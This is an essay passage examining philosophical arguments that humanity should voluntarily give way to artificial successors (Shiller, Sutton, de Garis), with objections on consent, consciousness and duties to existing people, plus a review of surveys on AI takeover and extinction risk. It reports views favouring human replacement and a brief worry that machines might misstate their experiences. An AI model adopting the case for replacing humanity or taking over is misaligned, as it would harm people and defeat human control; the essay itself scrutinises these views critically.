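Such an argument comes from Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in 2017. It makes no appeal to evolution. In fact, Shiller blames evolution for many human problems, because it selected traits that helped our ancestors survive and breed, whether or not they made them happy. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
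2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than humans can.
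5. So once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two steps and defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose a government burns coal for a small gain now, which greatly harms people two centuries later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in two centuries will be different from those who would have existed without it. Those who suffer can't complain that they would have been better off without the policy, because they would never have existed. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that our duties to the future concern how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse-off population for a small gain, there is a similar reason to choose a better-off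 one at a small sacrifice.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as means of extinction. He wants humanity to shrink over generations while the last people enjoy the company of their artificial descendants. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for humanity to do, but he doesn't say that it is a duty or that anyone should be stopped from having children.

He also answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He replies that designers could include whatever amount of imperfection is best, which is unlikely to be exactly the amount humans have. The second is that humans could be improved through medicine instead. He thinks starting afresh would be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and land. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial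 beings could be more varied than people, and that a token number of people could remain.

That last concession matters because humanity is not extinct if some people remain, and the argument for replacing everyone then becomes very weak. In a paper discussed by AI Frontiers, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to artificial beings with an enormous capacity for well-being and 0.01% to humans. Even someone who cares only about total well-being would gain almost nothing by eliminating humanity to free up that last 0.01%.

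### Consent

Sutton and Shiller both want replacement to be voluntary, but it is hard to see how a whole species could volunteer. If every woman had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. With 30 years per generation, a population of eight billion would fall below one million after 13 generations, or about 390 years.

Now suppose that 1% of people, 80 million, refuse and have three children per woman, and that their descendants do the same. That group grows by half in each generation. After 13 generations it has

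80 million × 1.5¹³ ≈ 15.6 billion people,

nearly twice the original population. Real families would not follow their ancestors' plans so faithfully, and land might run short, but small groups that keep having children can easily defeat a voluntary extinction. To complete it, someone would have to persuade almost everyone for centuries or use the force that Shiller rules out.

Sutton faces a different difficulty. If succession is inevitable, it will happen whether or not people agree to it. He could answer that people can still choose how it happens, for example by deciding whether to add artificial parts to their own brains. This would make some of the change voluntary, but those who declined would still have to live with whatever the others became.

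In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher de Garis calls supporters of building vastly superhuman machines "Cosmists" and opponents "Terrans", and expects a war between them to kill billions of people late this century. He extrapolates the death toll from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which are far too few data points to support it. Whether or not such a war happens, the Terrans object that Cosmists would be risking everyone's life, including people who never agreed to the risk. De Garis sides partly with the Cosmists. In an essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he considers humanity's destruction a lesser tragedy than never building such machines, and admits that this sounds monstrous.

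### What existing people are owed

Shiller thinks our attachment to humanity resembles bias in favour of one's own sex or race. His critics think it is more like parents' love for their children, which most people consider good. AI Frontiers recommends a theory called Eigenism, on which people should give more weight to those they are more closely connected to. This avoids Shiller's conclusion but could excuse a good deal of indifference towards distant strangers, so the theory needs some limit on how quickly concern may fade as connections weaken.

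A critic can also reject Shiller's argument without any special attachment to humanity. Racial prejudice wrongs actual people who have a claim to better treatment, but artificial beings that nobody creates don't exist to have such a claim. Shiller's coal example doesn't remove this difference, because the coal policy leads to people who live badly, whereas continuing the human species could lead to people who live reasonably well, if not as well as possible. A critic can therefore believe that it is wrong to bring about bad lives while denying that people must give up good lives to make room for better ones.

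This reply implies that, as far as our duties go, a future of moderately happy people is no worse than a future of extremely happy ones that we could have brought about with little sacrifice. Shiller would call that implausible, and many philosophers who work on future generations would agree with him. But not all of them would accept that replacing humanity would require little sacrifice. Many people work on projects, from family farms to scientific theories, that they expect others to continue, and they might lose much of what gives their lives meaning if they knew that humanity was being phased out.

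Artificial beings might supply some of that continuity. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because it matters that human-like lives continue after we die. This is a reason to create artificial offspring but not to stop having human ones, since two lines of descendants would provide more continuity than one.

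*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They thought human extinction should be prevented, but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped humanity out but let it recover. Much of their concern was therefore probably about the deaths. A peaceful succession would involve no early deaths, so the study doesn't show what they would think of it.

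### Whether the successors would be conscious

Replacement would be a disaster by Shiller's own standard if the successors had no experiences, because nobody would be left to have any well-being. He assumes that they would be conscious and defends this only briefly, in a footnote. He argues there that if engineers can copy what neurons do, they can build something that acts as people do for similar reasons, and that it would be odd to deny that it feels as people do.

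This argument works best for something like a brain emulation. It is weaker for a language model, which learned to write about pain and joy from people who felt them and would probably write about them whether or not it felt anything. Two respondents to the 2012–2013 survey raised related doubts. George Deane warned against confusing HLMI with conscious machines, since nobody knows the essential features of consciousness. Caspar Bowden asked how anyone could assess a machine that had reasons to claim experiences it lacked, or to hide ones it had.

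Simple arithmetic shows how much rides on the answer. Suppose the same resources would support one unit of human well-being or ten units of artificial well-being, and that the chance of the artificial beings being conscious is *p*. Replacement then gives more well-being on average whenever

10 × *p* > 1,

that is, whenever *p* is above 10%. At 11%, this rule favours replacement despite an 89% chance that the new civilisation would contain no experience whatever. Shiller doesn't propose such a rule, and most people would treat this result as a reason to reject it.

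Even someone who accepts the arithmetic has a good reason to wait. If the successors' civilisation would last a million years, a delay of 1,000 years to study consciousness would use up 0.1% of that time, whereas replacing humanity too early could not be undone. Delay might be impossible if Sutton is right that nobody controls the process, but then nobody could act on the argument for choosing replacement either.

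Shiller considers doubt about artificial consciousness reasonable. He lists it as one of three ways to resist his conclusion, along with the view that human value can't be replaced and the view that people owe little to future generations. He adds that relying on this doubt alone is precarious, because a better theory of the mind could remove it.

### What the surveys measured

Surveys since 1972 have covered closely related subjects, but not this exact claim. The most recent figures are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the LEAP panel's answers from May and June 2026. The table shows them alongside the older results.

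| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines | About half "negligible", most others "substantial", a few "overwhelming" |
| Goertzel and colleagues, 2009 | Chance of a bad outcome for humanity if an AGI passes the Turing test | Four of 21 people gave more than 60%, whoever built the AGI |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Median 75%, mean 62% |
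| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Chance that HLMI's long-run impact is an existential catastrophe | Mean 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Chance by 2100 that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

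Michie's survey question was about loss of control, which Butler expected people to survive in comfort. Because the question used the word "risk", respondents also had little opportunity to say they would welcome a takeover.

The AGI-09 question covered many kinds of harm. The organisers asked about an AGI built by an open-source project, by the US military and by a private company, and most participants gave different estimates for the three. Several feared the people who would control the AGI more than the machine itself. A dictator gaining control of an obedient AGI would count as a bad outcome for humanity, even though humanity would not have been replaced.

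Müller and Bostrom's 75% is a forecast of machines' ability. Respondents assumed that HLMI existed and estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within 30 years. Group medians ranged from 50% among the most-cited authors to 90% among people from the AGI conferences. A machine could exceed everyone at medicine, law and engineering while people still decided what it worked on, so believing in superintelligence is at most part of believing that machines will take humanity's place.

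The 18% for existential catastrophe is also an average of very different groups. Weighted by the number of respondents, the mean was about 22% for the two conference groups and 7% for the Greek association and the most-cited authors. Respondents could also interpret "existential catastrophe" in two ways. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished threats to humans from threats to all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under the second meaning, a future in which people vanish and happy machines spread through space would hardly be a catastrophe. A respondent who expected that future might have put it under "extremely good", which received an average of 24%. The share of respondents who believed in succession could therefore be higher or lower than either figure suggests.

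Grace and colleagues asked about extinction more directly, but combined it with severe disempowerment, so their results don't separate a world without people from one in which people have lost control. Each respondent saw one of three versions:

| Cause and period | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 41% |

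Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second version cannot be more likely than the first. Yet more people gave the second version a probability of at least 10%. Different people answered each version, and the four-point gap could be due to chance, but naming a specific cause may also have made extinction easier to imagine.

The 2026 panel's threshold is much lower than extinction, since a disaster that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive. The question also excludes peaceful succession, because it counts deaths within five years, and a population that shrinks over centuries has no unusual number of deaths. A panellist who was certain that machines would peacefully replace humanity by 2100 could therefore have answered 0%.

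No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether machines will replace humanity, or whether the researchers would approve. Organisers would need to ask about these separately. They could ask for the probability that, 1,000 years from now, machines will sustain a civilisation and no biological humans will be alive. They could also ask how good or bad that would be if nobody had died early or acted under pressure, and if the machines were conscious. Telling half the sample instead that the machines were not conscious would show how much the answers depend on machine consciousness.

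The closest thing to a direct vote among people interested in AI comes from de Garis's lectures. He usually ended by asking whether humanity should build vastly superhuman machines despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. Audiences split about evenly, with neither side usually getting more than 60%. However, the audiences had just heard de Garis speak, and he gives no count of the votes. Accepting a risk of human extinction is also different from wanting it to happen.

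AI Frontiers cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% would accept it because AI will be morally superior. These figures are one person's impressions of colleagues. The essay adds that people who accept extinction on fitness grounds may not say so, so even a proper survey might undercount them.

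One survey has asked members of the public about this claim fairly directly. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) invited readers to choose among 12 futures he had described in a book about superintelligence, including "Descendants" and "Conquerors", and 14,866 people had responded when he published the page. Anyone could take part, and the survey accompanied the book, so its respondents can't be taken as representative of the public or of researchers.

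More conventional polls address the claim less directly. In a 2023 survey of Americans, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. If the same people answered both items, at least 5% agreed with both. They may have expected people to cause the extinction by using AI as a weapon. Agreeing that extinction is likely also doesn't show whether respondents expected machines to take over afterwards, or whether they would mind.

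Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely US voters in which 80% preferred a statement beginning "AI should serve people, not replace them", 10% preferred the alternative and 10% were unsure. The poll does not show how many voters oppose AI replacing humanity, because the statement also covered human control, concentrated power, children, privacy and companies' liability, and a voter could have chosen it for any of these. "Replace" could also have meant taking people's jobs. The alternative called for fast progress and light regulation and did not mention replacement, so choosing it did not imply support for replacing humanity.
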